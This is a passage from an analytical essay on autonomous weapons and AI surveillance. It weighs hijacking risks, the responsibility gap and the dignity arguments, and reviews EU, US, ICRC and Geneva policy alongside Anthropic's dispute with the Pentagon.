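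An enemy can also exploit a weapon that identifies everything correctly. Scharre calls using a machine's predictable behaviour against it "behavioral hacking". American prosecutors charged a London trader in 2015 with manipulating markets in this way, and a regulator held him at least partly responsible for the conditions behind the flash crash of 2010. If an enemy learned that a navy's drone boats always return fire, he could provoke them when the navy badly wanted to avoid a battle. An enemy can provoke soldiers too, but an officer can tell them not to return fire.

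### Hijacking and recall

Defenders of autonomy can reasonably answer much of this by pointing out that a drone without a radio link cannot be hijacked through one. When a pilot controls a drone remotely, an enemy may be able to use the same link to send it commands. The drone in Zaporizhzhia, for example, had no pilot for an enemy to impersonate. An army worried about hijacking therefore has a reason to prefer autonomous drones even where nobody is jamming its signals.

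Removing the link blocks only one route of attack. An attacker can still tamper with the drone's software before launch or deceive its camera in flight, and the army will find it much harder to respond. Vignard asks how operators who have lost contact with a weapon would know that someone had compromised it. If they did find out, they would need some way to repair it remotely, recall it or shut it down, and the officer in case C has no way to do any of these.

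Suppose, using invented figures, that in 1,000 drone flights with a radio link, operators call off 30 attacks after spotting civilians and save two lives each time. The enemy hijacks four other drones through the link and kills five people with each. The link saves 60 lives and leads to 20 deaths, so removing it would result in 40 more deaths overall. If jamming blocked three-quarters of the recalls but the enemy still hijacked four drones, the link would save only 15 lives and still lead to 20 deaths, so removing it would save five lives overall.

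A radio link is most useful where there are many civilians and the signal usually gets through, and least useful at a heavily jammed front that civilians have left. In a city, the case for removing the link to improve security is weak unless hijacking is common.

Engineers can also design a drone to accept only an order to abort over its radio link. Someone who forges that order can stop the strike but cannot choose a new target. This works only if the radio is isolated from the rest of the drone's software, because a flaw in the radio could otherwise give an attacker wider access. Armies may still dislike the design, because an enemy who learned to forge the order could stop a whole attack.

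The US Department of Defense's AI principles call for the ability to "disengage or deactivate deployed systems that demonstrate unintended behavior". A drone without a communications link can meet this requirement only by stopping itself, for example when it leaves its search area. If an attacker has altered the software that makes it stop, this safeguard may fail when the army needs it.

### How much of the risk comes from delegation

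Attackers can take over machines even when people are in charge of them. Scharre describes two hackers who showed in 2015 that they could remotely control the steering, brakes and transmission of certain cars on the road. Vignard cites a 2014 review of American weapons that found significant weaknesses in nearly all the systems tested. Most of those weapons presumably did not select their own targets.

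A hijacked piloted drone may be more useful to an attacker than a compromised autonomous one. The attacker gets live video and the controls, so he can choose whom to kill. Someone who corrupts an autonomous drone's classifier can influence what it attacks, but must wait for the drone to come across a suitable object.

This difference also appears in the Pentagon's rules. The 2012 version of the Department of Defense's directive referred to "loss of control of the system to unauthorized parties". The 2023 version instead refers to unauthorised parties "interfering with the operation of the system", which also covers an enemy who misleads a weapon without controlling it.

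Delegating lethal decisions to a machine removes a person who might refuse to act on false information. Scharre argues that soldiers who received a radio order to attack their own side would probably dismiss it as a clumsy trick, and that they would question target coordinates that matched their own base. An autonomous weapon cannot consider the wider situation in this way. Defense One (2015) therefore proposed "human firewalls", because testers can protect a system only against dangers they know about.

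People are good at rejecting absurd orders, such as one to bomb their own headquarters, so a clever attacker would send a plausible one. If he added an ordinary house to a list of a thousand others, an officer with 20 seconds for each would probably approve it. Human approval is an effective defense against hacking only when the officer has independent evidence and enough time to use it. Approval needs the same conditions to be a real check against honest mistakes.

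Delegating the decision to a machine therefore adds only the harm that a human operator would have prevented. That harm could be large for a drone that searches a town, where a pilot would notice that the target was a bus. It is close to zero for the drones that strayed into the Baltic states if nobody was watching their cameras. Better security would reduce it in both cases, so the hacking objection to autonomous weapons depends on how secure they are, and it applies to many other weapons as well.

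### When AI does the hacking

AI has made these attacks faster and reduced the skill they require. In 2016 an American military research agency held a contest to see whether machines could find and repair software flaws within seconds while attacking their opponents' flaws. *The limits of human oversight at machine speed*, an opinion piece in The Cipher Brief, argues that AI can now carry out the whole process by itself and does some narrow tasks better than people.

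Surveillance systems are probably the easier targets. They include huge numbers of internet-connected cameras, many owned by people like the Israeli farmer, who have no security staff. If AI makes it easy to search all of these cameras for weaknesses, an attacker no longer has to decide which few are worth the effort. More leaks seem likely, and perhaps more false entries in police records. But police can disconnect and repair a compromised server, and they can delete a false entry once they know about it.

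Weapons usually have fewer connections to the outside world, so they are harder to reach. They can also be harder to repair, especially when thousands of drones are in crates near the front. Vignard cites an estimate that software flaws in general went unrepaired for an average of ten months. If an army took that long, a flaw that an enemy's AI found in an afternoon could remain useful for most of a year. Captured drones give the enemy more to examine, and AI could help search unencrypted code like that from Zaporizhzhia for mistakes.

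Armies can use the same AI to find flaws in their own weapons first. They have the full code and can study it for months before launch, which an enemy usually cannot do. It is hard to say whether attackers or defenders will benefit more, but without a radio link, a defender cannot fix anything once the drone is in the air.

The speed of attacks also creates pressure to remove people from the defence of these systems. The Cipher Brief argues that if an enemy can exploit a flaw within minutes, a defender who waits for a person to review each repair will lose. It considers this an easier case than autonomous weapons because a failure means "a compromised network rather than a destroyed building". That distinction is reasonable for a police database, but it is less reassuring when the network supplies software to armed drones, because an unreviewed repair could change what they attack.

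## Responsibility and dignity: objections that do not depend on error rates

An army could in principle answer objections about error, malfunction and hacking by building a better machine, but two other objections are harder to answer that way. One is that if an autonomous weapon kills people wrongfully, there may be nobody whom a court or a grieving family could fairly hold responsible. The other is that nobody's death should depend on a process, however accurate, that cannot understand what a life is worth.

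### Sparrow's argument

In *Killer Robots* (2007), the philosopher Robert Sparrow imagines an aircraft, run by advanced AI, that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and clearly want to surrender. The aircraft has not mistaken them for anyone else. It has its reasons, perhaps that guarding prisoners would cost too much, but none that could justify the attack. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge. Sparrow asks whom a court should try instead, and his argument runs roughly as follows:

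1. A way of fighting is just only if people can fairly hold someone responsible for the deaths it causes, above all the wrongful ones.
2. When an autonomous weapon makes a wrongful choice of its own, it is unfair to hold the programmer responsible.
3. It is also unfair to hold the commander responsible.
4. Nobody can hold the machine responsible.
5. It is therefore wrong to use such weapons in war.

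Sparrow bases the first premise on respect. He thinks we treat our enemies "like vermin" if nobody will answer for killing them, and that their relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and why. The practical reason is that courts cannot deter war crimes if they have nobody to try. He allows for accidents but objects to weapons that typically leave nobody responsible, which he thinks is part of what is wrong with anti-personnel mines.

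The programmer may have warned the army that the machine sometimes attacks the wrong targets. If the machine learns from experience, it will also make choices that the programmer could neither predict nor control. Sparrow compares blaming the programmer to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home. A commander who fires artillery accepts the risk that some shells will land in the wrong place, and is responsible if they do. But if a weapon really chooses its own targets, Sparrow argues, the commander's orders influence its actions without determining them, and it would be unjust to punish her for its choices.

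As for the machine, he thinks responsibility requires the possibility of punishment, and that punishment requires suffering. If a machine could suffer in a way that moved us to pity, it would have a moral claim on us too, and there would be little point in sending it to war to spare human soldiers.

The machines Sparrow describes are in a similar position to child soldiers, who are independent enough that their commanders do not fully control them but not mature enough to be held responsible for what they do.

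Sparrow's argument covers fewer weapons than his paper's title suggests. It concerns machines that form and revise something like beliefs and values, and he accepts that the weapons of 2007 raised no new problem of this kind. The drone in case C, whose classifier stopped learning before launch, is much closer to artillery than to the aircraft Sparrow describes. The swarm that Russian freelancers tried to build, in which a language model would choose whether to attack, would have been somewhat closer to Sparrow's aircraft.

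The responsibility gap arises only when the machine kills someone wrongfully. If it kills the enemy soldiers its commander wanted it to kill, she can easily answer for their deaths. The argument therefore depends on some wrongful killings, though not on a high error rate.

### What commanders and states can answer for

The philosophers Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller think the comparison with child soldiers supports the opposite conclusion. In *Just War and Robots' Killings* (2015), they discuss killings by children abducted by the Lord's Resistance Army, a rebel group in central Africa. They write that its leader, Joseph Kony, and the adults who helped him arm the children are undoubtedly responsible. In their view, it is negligent to give a dangerous task to someone who is nearly competent to do it, and whoever does so is responsible for the result.

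The political philosopher Alex Leveringhaus makes a similar point in *Morally Repugnant Weaponry?* (2022). A commander who launches an autonomous weapon knows that it may do something unforeseen, even if she does not know what it will do at a given moment.

This is a good answer to Sparrow's third premise. Suppose a man lets an aggressive dog off its lead in a park and it bites a child. He chose to let it loose, even though he did not choose which child it bit and may have hoped it would bite nobody. Similarly, it can be fair to hold a commander responsible for the launch even if it would be unfair to treat her as though she had picked the victims herself.

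Criminal law covers less than this. Under the doctrine of command responsibility, commanders answer for crimes by their subordinates. Heller quotes the legal scholar Michael Schmitt, who applies the doctrine to a subordinate who programs a weapon to commit war crimes. The commander is also accountable if she knew or should have known about it and did nothing. But the doctrine requires a human subordinate to have committed a crime. If a weapon kills civilians in a way that nobody involved foresaw, there is no crime that the commander could have prevented or punished.

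Heller accepts that this gap exists but points out that the same gap exists with human soldiers. A soldier who destroys a Red Cross ambulance because he honestly believes it is a tank has not committed a war crime, even if his belief was grossly careless. In Heller's view, the gap would count against autonomous weapons only if they caused more of these unpunishable deaths than soldiers do, which would turn the objection back into one about error rates.

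Critics also worry that so many people help to build and use an autonomous weapon that each can blame the others. Heller replies that a larger group is more likely to include someone who knew about the flaw. In his example, a weapon mistakes police uniforms for military ones and kills several policemen. The officer who activated it did not know that it could not tell the uniforms apart, but the programmer who tested it did, and a court could convict him. Prosecutors also do not always have to name the people who committed a crime. In cases against commanders, the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held that it was enough to identify the perpetrators as members of a unit under the commander's control.

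The legal scholar Marta Bo agrees that the law already leaves many civilian deaths unpunished, but she does not think this is inevitable. In *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (2025), she blames laws that mainly punish intended harm, governments that do not want to investigate, and a targeting process that divides each decision among many people. An analyst can think the commander pressed him for a low estimate of civilian deaths, while the commander can think she relied on good intelligence. When Bo wrote, nobody had been prosecuted for a war crime involving an autonomous weapon or an AI targeting system.

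The American record supports her account of how governments treat such deaths. After a US strike on a medical facility in Afghanistan killed at least 42 people in 2015, the US government called it a "tragic incident". After another US strike in the country killed ten civilians in 2021, seven of them children, the government called it a "tragic mistake", as Crootof (2026) recalls in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*. Heller is right that autonomous weapons did not create the gap. But if the law already fails many victims, that is a reason to change it before armies add weapons that could make it fail more often.

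States can answer for some harm even when no individual can. Leveringhaus cites the case of Staff Sergeant Robert Bales, an American soldier who left his base in Afghanistan without permission and went on a shooting rampage. Prosecutors charged him with murdering 17 civilians. The United States compensated the people affected, although he had acted outside the chain of command. A state can likewise compensate people harmed by its own drone. But their relatives would still not know who had decided what, or why, and Sparrow thinks they are owed that knowledge too.

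### Harm without blame

Simpson and Müller also question whether every wrongful death needs a culprit. Engineers design a bridge to withstand certain loads and weather. If it collapses in a flood expected once in 300 years, people may die without anyone being to blame, because the money for a stronger bridge could do more good elsewhere. Simpson and Müller call the required degree of reliability the "tolerance level". A weapon might have one too. For example, an army might accept a machine that attacked one civilian for every 100 combatants, if no one could build a better one and soldiers would do worse.

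People who use a bridge benefit from it, but civilians in an enemy country never agreed to face armed robots. To address this difference, Simpson and Müller adapt an example from the philosopher James Lenman, in which 20 million people each face a small risk of death and a government can choose among policies to reduce it.

| Policy | Risk of death | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 1 in 500,000 for everyone | 40 |
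| E | 1 in 1 million for everyone | 20 |
| F | 1 in 19 million for 19 million people, 1 in 100,000 for the other million | 11 |
| G | None for 10 million people, 1 in 1 million for the other 10 million | 10 |

Policy F saves more lives than Policy E, but it makes a million people five times less safe for the benefit of everyone else. Policy G also distributes risk unequally, but it makes everyone safer than before. Simpson and Müller think a good enough autonomous weapon would resemble Policy G. The army's own soldiers would face no risk, and the enemy's civilians would face less than they would from human troops. The army would also have to make the remaining risk as low as the technology allows.

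This is a strong reply to the claim that blameless deaths are always intolerable, but a weapon could reduce total civilian deaths and still resemble F. If its classifier almost never attacked women or children but often mistook armed farmers for fighters, it would make other civilians safer by putting the farmers at greater risk. The comparison also assumes that the army would otherwise have made the same attacks with soldiers.

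### Three deaths and an arrest

The deaths in Zaporizhzhia, where a Russian drone apparently hit an apartment building on its way to a petrol station, are a useful test because nobody seems to have intended them. Sparrow's argument barely applies here. The drone's software had nothing like beliefs or values to revise, and the people who sent an experimental drone into a city must have known that it might go astray and that they could not call it back. They are morally responsible for taking that risk with other people's lives.

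Their criminal responsibility is less certain. Heller gives the example of a bombardier whose bombs drift into a civilian area on an unexpected wind, which is an accident and not a war crime. A failure to clear a building might also be an accident if the drone's operators had good reason to think it would fly high enough. If earlier drones had hit buildings too, it would look more like recklessness, which is sometimes enough for a war crime under customary international law. A court would also have to decide whether the petrol station was a lawful target.

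The case may never reach court, since Russia is unlikely to hand over whoever launched the drone. The same would be true if a pilot had steered it into the wall. Autonomy may even have helped the investigators, who learned more about the plan from the unencrypted code and stored pictures than they would have from fragments of an artillery shell.

Someone arrested after a false match is in a much better position than someone killed by an autonomous weapon. She is alive and knows which force arrested her. In England she can sue its chief constable for false imprisonment without proving that anyone meant her harm, and the police then have to show that the arrest was lawful. They may be able to, since an officer can have reasonable grounds to suspect an innocent person. In that case she may get nothing, and policing too may have caused harm for which no one is to blame.

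Her advantage comes mainly from living in a country at peace with working courts. If an unstaffed security gate trapped her by mistake, she could sue its owner, even though no human decided to hold her. A family that loses someone in a foreign war to shellfire that soldiers aimed carefully usually has nobody to sue. The chance of redress therefore depends much more on whether the harm happens in policing or in war than on whether a human or a machine made the decision.

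Human approval also does not guarantee that the right person answers for a strike. Sparrow noted in 2007 that a version of his problem arises when a fighter pilot depends on a computer to tell friend from foe. In case B an officer gave approval, but if he had 20 seconds and no other evidence, it would be unfair to put most of the blame on him. Bo describes a similar pattern in some aviation cases, where computers took over more of the flying but responsibility stayed mainly with the pilot.

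The responsibility gap is a contingent objection by the definition used earlier, because it would disappear if the machine never killed anyone wrongfully. A government could also narrow the gap without improving the machine, by requiring a named officer to answer for the risks of each launch, making the reckless killing of civilians easier to prosecute, and compensating every family it wrongs.

### Killing without understanding

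The objection from dignity would still apply after all these reforms. Christof Heyns, the former UN investigator, stated it most directly in a 2016 essay that Heller quotes. He wrote that a machine is "bloodless and without morality or mortality", and so cannot do justice to the gravity of a decision to use force, even if it is more accurate than a person. He thought a human should make each such decision afresh. He had earlier held that states might be obliged to use machines that followed the law better than soldiers did. The two views are consistent only if saving enough lives could outweigh the affront to dignity.

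Other critics emphasise compassion. According to Heller's (2025) reply to his critics, *The Fetishization of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, the philosopher Peter Asaro and several others hold that a person must take part in each decision to kill because only a person can choose not to kill.

The philosophers Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser make a different argument, about the killer's reasons. They hold that moral reasoning cannot be reduced to a set of rules and that a machine cannot act for the right reasons, according to *No Such Thing as Killer Robots*, a Journal of Applied Philosophy paper that rejects both their argument and Sparrow's. Suppose a soldier attacks only lawful targets, but does so because he enjoys killing. Many people would still think it wrong to send him. A machine would not enjoy killing, but it would have no good reasons for it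 either.

An obvious reply is that a bullet has no reasons either, and nobody objects to that because the person who fires it has reasons. Purves and his colleagues answer that an autonomous weapon is not inert like a bullet, since its purpose is to decide who should live or die. Heller thinks that such weapons decide nothing and only carry out targeting rules that people have given them. Both descriptions are partly right about case C, because people chose the kind of target, but nobody had a reason for killing this soldier instead of the one beside him.

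Even if Purves and his colleagues are right, the objection is not absolute. They write that a cut in civilian deaths from 10,000 to 1,000 might well override it.

### Two identical missiles

In a hypothetical case, identical missiles kill two soldiers from the same unit, Marek and Pavel, at the same moment. A person watching a screen aimed the first missile at Marek. An officer launched the second to look for enemy soldiers, and its software selected Pavel. The software kills civilians by mistake less often than human operators do. Both men were lawful targets, neither was trying to surrender, and neither saw the missile coming. It is difficult to say what wrong Pavel suffered that Marek did not.

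The dignity objection cannot rest on what the victim felt. Some critics argue that people find it worse to be targeted by a machine, and the legal scholar Ozlem Ulgen cites evidence from drone strikes in Yemen. Heller replies that this evidence concerns drones flown by people, and that the victim of a long-range weapon cannot know what aimed it. Some people might even prefer a machine, because it would not be killing them out of racial or religious hatred.

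The software's accuracy protects civilians, but it did not help Pavel, because he was the kind of person it was supposed to kill. Marek had a small chance of mercy, because the operator could have decided to let him live. Leveringhaus considers this ability to refuse an order to kill the most important thing that a person adds.

Suppose that in 1,000 attacks human operators kill 50 civilians by mistake and spare ten enemy soldiers out of pity, while the software kills 20 civilians and spares no soldiers. Using the software saves 30 civilians, but ten soldiers die whom human operators would have spared. The soldiers' loss is real, but it is hard to say they were wronged, because they had no right to mercy, while the civilians had a right not to be attacked. Heller adds that mercy can also lead to deaths. A German soldier whom an enemy spared at Anzio in the Second World War might have gone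 on to murder prisoners.

A programmer could also give Pavel the same odds as Marek by making the software spare one lawful target in every hundred at random. This would probably not satisfy many people who object to the way Pavel died. If so, they object because they think someone should have considered him, not because of his chance of survival.

The political theorist Elke Schwarz and the ethicist Neil Renic defend a view of this sort in *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason* (2025), their response to Heller. They argue that even a soldier who fires without knowing whom he will hit understands what a human target is and what it means to kill one, whereas a machine does not.

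Marek's operator presumably had this understanding, but he may not have used it. Heller cites a drone pilot who compared killing people to squashing ants. If dignity requires the killer to think about the value of his victim's life, many people killed by humans were denied it too. If it requires only that the killer be capable of such thoughts, the officer who launched the second missile also met that requirement. The remaining difference, small but real, is that nobody capable of such thoughts ever considered Pavel in particular.

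To see why that might matter, suppose that both men's widows receive identical letters of condolence. Marek's commander wrote the letter to Marek's widow, but a computer generated the one to Pavel's widow and posted it without anyone reading it. Pavel's widow would have good reason to feel insulted if she found out. Identical outcomes can therefore differ morally because of what somebody did or did not think. But a letter of condolence is meant to express sympathy, and a missile is not. Marek's widow might take little comfort from learning that a person had looked at her husband and chosen to kill him.

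### The soldier in the wood

A third soldier, Jan, is killed when an artillery crew shells a wood because enemy troops are somewhere inside. Nobody considered Jan in particular. His case makes the dignity argument harder to defend, because if his death does not violate his dignity, the lack of individual judgment is not enough to show that Pavel's death violated his.

Heller argues in a 2023 critique that every objection treating machine killing as wrong in itself applies equally to methods that states have used for decades without much ethical protest. He relies heavily on examples of such methods. The Mark 46 torpedo, in service since the 1960s, can hunt for any submarine within range. Soldiers use barrage fire to fill an area with bullets or shells without aiming at anyone in it, and the crew of a B-52 bomber at 25,000 feet cannot see the people below.

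Leveringhaus reaches a similar conclusion in his survey, although he has more sympathy for the critics. Soldiers often die because they were in the wrong place at the wrong time, and he sees no moral difference between a mortar shell that happens to hit a soldier and software that happens to select him. He argues that either all such killing threatens human dignity, which would support pacifism, or none of it does. He still thinks something is lost when a machine replaces a person who could refuse to kill, so the humanitarian benefits must be large to justify the replacement.

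Schwarz and Renic reply that the older weapons Heller discusses are not comparable with the ones that worry critics most, which will use AI to identify targets by much broader criteria and with much more autonomy, but this is a difference of degree. They also argue that older practices left control with a human who understood killing and could take responsibility for it, but the officer who launches an autonomous weapon also understands killing.

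A better point in their response is that the machine takes over a role a person used to have. Nobody picks out individual soldiers when shelling a wood, so shelling has no such role to take over. Someone had to pick out Marek, whereas Pavel's missile let the army single out a man without anyone looking at him. Schwarz and Renic think this role is shrinking even where people formally keep it. They cite a report that people using Project Maven could sign off on as many as 80 targets an hour, or one every 45 seconds.

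In his 2025 reply, Heller asks why a machine's lack of understanding should make war more violent. He says he would join the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots if autonomous weapons could never follow the law better than soldiers, and complains that no evidence could change his critics' minds. That complaint is fair when critics are predicting how the weapons will perform, but it has much less force when they are defending a moral principle. Most people think it would be wrong to kill a healthy patient and give his organs to five others, and the number of lives saved would not prove them mistaken. Heller's argument from consistency is stronger, because he asks critics to apply their own principle to weapons they already accept.

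Sparrow's later work shows how difficult this is. In *Robots and respect* (2016), he concludes that the objections he surveyed do not rule out every use of autonomous weapons, then looks for a firmer basis for objecting in the respect that soldiers owe their enemies. But as Heller points out, Sparrow also accepts that a robot could simply be an officer's tool for trying to kill someone whose identity is not yet settled. If so, the officer can respect or disrespect Pavel much as the artillery crew can respect or disrespect Jan.

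Critics can avoid the inconsistency by concluding that shelling is also worse than people have assumed. This is a respectable position, and Leveringhaus thinks the debate could be useful for re-examining older ways of killing. But the objection would then apply to much of modern war, so autonomous weapons would no longer be a special case.

### Sorting people by face

The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots also says that these weapons dehumanise people by reducing them to data points. Facial recognition literally does this to every passer-by, and no officer considers the person unless the system raises an alert. If reducing people to data violates their dignity, a street camera does so far more often than any weapon.

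A supporter of the cameras could answer that the affront is tiny and worth accepting. Defense One notes that dignity is a vague concept and that people sometimes trade it for security, as when they let airport staff search them like criminal suspects. This probably explains why many people tolerate the cameras. But if people can accept small affronts to dignity in exchange for security, then anyone who thinks that no benefit could justify machine killing has to explain why it is more than a very large affront of the same sort, which might still be worth accepting if it saved enough civilians.

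Heyns's own version is more precise, because it concerns only decisions to use force. In case A an officer makes that decision, and the unstaffed turnstile only stays shut, so both pass his test. Case C fails it. A police robot that handcuffed anyone the camera flagged would also fail, even if it never injured anyone, so the test does not separate killing from policing as such. In case B, an officer who approves a name every 45 seconds may pass the test only formally.

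Someone could narrow the principle further and say that it is wrong for a machine to select a person for death. This version excludes the camera, because it doesn't kill, and the shell, because it doesn't select its victims. It fits case C exactly, but without independent support it merely restates the conclusion. The way courts work might provide that support. Legislators write general rules, but a judge still hears each defendant, even when the result seems obvious, because the rule may not fit that defendant.

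This reasoning is weak in Pavel's case, since the law of war allows his enemies to kill him for belonging to an army, and no soldier gets a hearing before an attack. It is much stronger for a man who lives among civilians and is on a list because of his phone records and contacts. Whether an army may kill him depends on what he himself has done, so a person has something to judge. The case for individual judgment is therefore strongest when an army works through a list of names, which is also when automated targeting most resembles a police watchlist.

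## How law, AI companies and the public draw the line

European Union law restricts machine surveillance more tightly than machine killing, although one might expect the reverse if machine killing is wrong in a way that machine surveillance is not.

### European law on cameras and weapons

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act, passed in 2024, prohibits police from using live facial recognition in public places, with three exceptions. They may use it to search for missing people and victims of crimes such as abduction, to prevent a terrorist attack or an imminent threat to life, and to find suspects in certain serious crimes, such as murder or armed robbery. A country must pass its own law before its police can rely on these exceptions. A court or an independent authority must normally approve each use in advance, though in an emergency police can start first and request approval within 24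 hours. Police may not make a decision that has adverse legal effects on someone based solely on the system's output.

The Metropolitan Police would find it hard to work under these rules. It chooses people for its watchlists by category of crime, while the Act lets police look only for specifically targeted individuals and would not let them look for someone wanted for shoplifting.

The EU's AI Act does not apply to AI that a country uses exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Police in Lyon may not arrest a man solely because facial recognition software matched his face, but nothing in the Act would stop a French drone from killing an enemy soldier solely because its classifier detected his uniform. The exemption depends on how the software is used, so the Act would apply to a police force that borrowed an army's face-matching program, but not to an army that used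 the police's program to choose targets.

The EU's AI Act exempts armies because the EU's treaties leave national security to each member country and because, according to the Act's preamble, international law is the more appropriate framework for lethal force. The exemption does not mean that lawmakers thought killing was less serious than surveillance. Leaving lethal force to international law is sensible if that law regulates it adequately, but no treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons.

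The EU has some say over weapons through the European Defence Fund, which pays for military research. The fund's 2021 rules bar it from financing lethal autonomous weapons that allow no meaningful human control over strikes on people. A member country can still build such a weapon with its own money. European law mostly reflects which uses lawmakers had the power to regulate, so it doesn't reliably show whether they think facial recognition in policing or automated targeting in war is worse.

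### Human judgment in American policy

The United States does not ban autonomous weapons either. Directive 3000.09 requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and Just Security notes that this phrase has no agreed definition. In 2016 American diplomats told the United Nations that the vagueness was deliberate, because the right level of judgment depends on where and how a weapon operates.

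The directive handles autonomy mainly through extra scrutiny. A weapon that selects its own targets generally needs senior officials' approval before development and again before use. Systems that defend a base or a crewed ship against sudden attack can skip this review if an operator supervises them and they target objects instead of people. The Pentagon therefore treats machines that target people as more worrying, but a weapon like the drone in case C could still pass the review if its tests went well enough. This is how an organisation would respond to a contingent objection.

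A flexible standard is useful because it can cover very different situations. If a person had to approve every shot, a ship would be almost defenceless against a volley of missiles. Yet a rule loose enough for missile defence would be far too loose for bombing a house. It is hard, however, to say what would violate the American standard. If one officer studies an hour of fresh footage before launching an autonomous drone and another only glances at a map, the second has probably exercised too little judgment, but the directive does not specify how much would be enough.

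Just Security reads the directive as not currently authorising any fully autonomous offensive weapon, and knows of no report that the United States has deployed one. The Pentagon has not confirmed this directly. Its policy may soon change. In June 2026 President Trump ordered the armed forces to adopt AI faster (Weaver, 2026, *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*). He also ordered a revised directive, which does not seem to have appeared by early December.

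The department has begun setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reported that the memo came exactly two months after the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, proposed the command. The new command suggests that American leaders see autonomy as something to manage and expand rather than as a moral boundary, though it does not show that the Pentagon will let weapons choose human targets.

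### The Red Cross proposal

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) sees a moral boundary but does not want to ban every weapon that selects its own targets. The ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) proposes a treaty that would prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people directly. The treaty would allow others but limit what they may attack, where, for how long, in what situations and on what scale.

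According to JURIST, a weapon counts as unpredictable if its operator cannot foresee the outcome of using it, whether because of its design or something that happens during use. This reason for a ban could disappear if engineers built a classifier whose behaviour they could predict, but the ban on targeting people would remain. An ICRC expert defended that ban with a version of the argument from dignity, saying that such weapons reduce human life to "data, algorithm, sensor and machine operations".

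Dignity does not explain very well where the ICRC draws the line. Suppose an autonomous drone finds an enemy tank with three soldiers inside and three more walking some distance behind it. Under the proposed rules, the drone could attack the tank and kill its crew, provided its user had kept to the limits on area and time, but it could not attack the three on foot. Yet no human would have considered the tank's crew as individuals either.

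Practical reasons explain the difference better. Hardly any civilians drive tanks, so a drone that attacks only tanks is unlikely to kill a farmer by mistake. A man on foot may be a farmer, or a soldier who is wounded or trying to surrender. A defender of the dignity argument could reply that an army attacks a tank because of what the tank can do, whoever is inside, so the drone classifies the tank and not its crew. That reply is somewhat persuasive, but it also allows a machine to kill people whom nobody has thought about, which is what the dignity argument objects to.

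The proposal would not cover some of the cases that trouble people most. The drone in Zaporizhzhia was apparently searching for an object such as a propane tank, so the ban on targeting people might not have applied to it, although the other rules might have. Lavender would fall outside the proposal altogether because an officer approved each strike.

The ICRC argues that states should act before autonomous weapons become common, as they did when they banned blinding laser weapons in the 1990s. That precedent is encouraging, but blinding lasers were easier to ban because few armies needed them. Russia and Ukraine are both testing autonomous drones because jamming defeats piloted ones. Inspectors would also find it harder to catch violations, since the same drone may be able to attack with or without a pilot.

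### What happened in Geneva

The ICRC hoped states would begin negotiating a treaty in November 2026, when members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons met in Geneva. The convention has 128 member countries and separate protocols for particular kinds of weapon, including blinding lasers. Its members decide by consensus, so any country can block an agreement.

Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiations on a binding protocol. JURIST reported that Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, counted 98 states that supported or were open to a binding agreement. Some states wanted to finish negotiations within a year.

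Russia objected to the agenda on the first day of the talks on autonomous weapons, so they had to go ahead informally. It argued that international humanitarian law already covers these weapons. According to *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026), the United States preferred voluntary rules and proposed five more years of talks about them. Two EU diplomats said that the UK, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel also resisted binding rules. France suggested a document with both binding and optional parts.

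*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the proposal was weakened during the last night. Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, but the account is detailed. Supporters gave up the word "protocol" and accepted an "instrument" that would mix binding and non-binding elements. Under the text at about two in the morning, states were still to "negotiate" an instrument that included "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly rejected both terms. By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate" and the text no longer mentioned prohibitions and restrictions.

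States adopted roughly that text. A group of government experts will work on an instrument in 2027 and 2028, and countries will decide only afterwards whether to make it binding. The Swiss ambassador who chaired the conference called this a "significant step forward". According to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), Max Tegmark, founder of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risks, complained that states had agreed to keep talking for a fourteenth year.

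The change from "negotiate" to "elaborate" may not matter, because experts can draft a good treaty under either word. Dropping "prohibitions and restrictions" is worse for the ICRC's plan, since the experts now have no instruction to prohibit anything. The consensus rule still applies, so Russia or the United States can block a binding protocol in 2028 too.

Russia's claim that existing law is enough is a serious one, and Heller and Nasu defend a similar position. But Russia also has an obvious interest in making that claim, because it is developing these weapons and using them in Ukraine. Interests may also influence the countries that favour a ban. A country that could never build a swarm of autonomous drones gives up little by banning them and gains some protection from neighbours that could.

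A government can support a treaty restricting autonomous weapons because it thinks machines should never choose human targets, because it expects the machines to make too many mistakes, or because it cannot afford them. The number of states on each side is therefore weak evidence about whether letting a machine decide to kill is wrong in itself.

Supporters could negotiate a treaty outside the convention, as Løvold recommends. States did this with anti-personnel mines in 1997, after talks within the convention produced weaker rules than many of them wanted. The mine treaty made the weapons much less acceptable, even though Russia and the United States never joined. But since 2025, Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states, all of which border Russia, have left it because they think they may need mines to defend themselves. A ban on autonomous weapons could come under the same pressure if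 its members believed that their enemies were winning battles with such weapons.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The AI company Anthropic tried to set limits on military use of its technology that the American government had not set for itself. It had signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or in fully autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon wanted to use it for all lawful purposes, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The talks failed in February 2026. The Pentagon then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which restricted the military's use of Claude and stopped defence contractors from using it in their work for the Pentagon.

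Anthropic gave very different reasons for the two limits. In a public statement on 26 February, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that mass domestic surveillance was incompatible with democratic values. The government can already buy records of people's movements and web browsing without a warrant, and he warned that AI could combine them into a detailed picture of anyone's life. More accurate AI would make this worse, so his objection to surveillance is mainly principled, in the sense used earlier.

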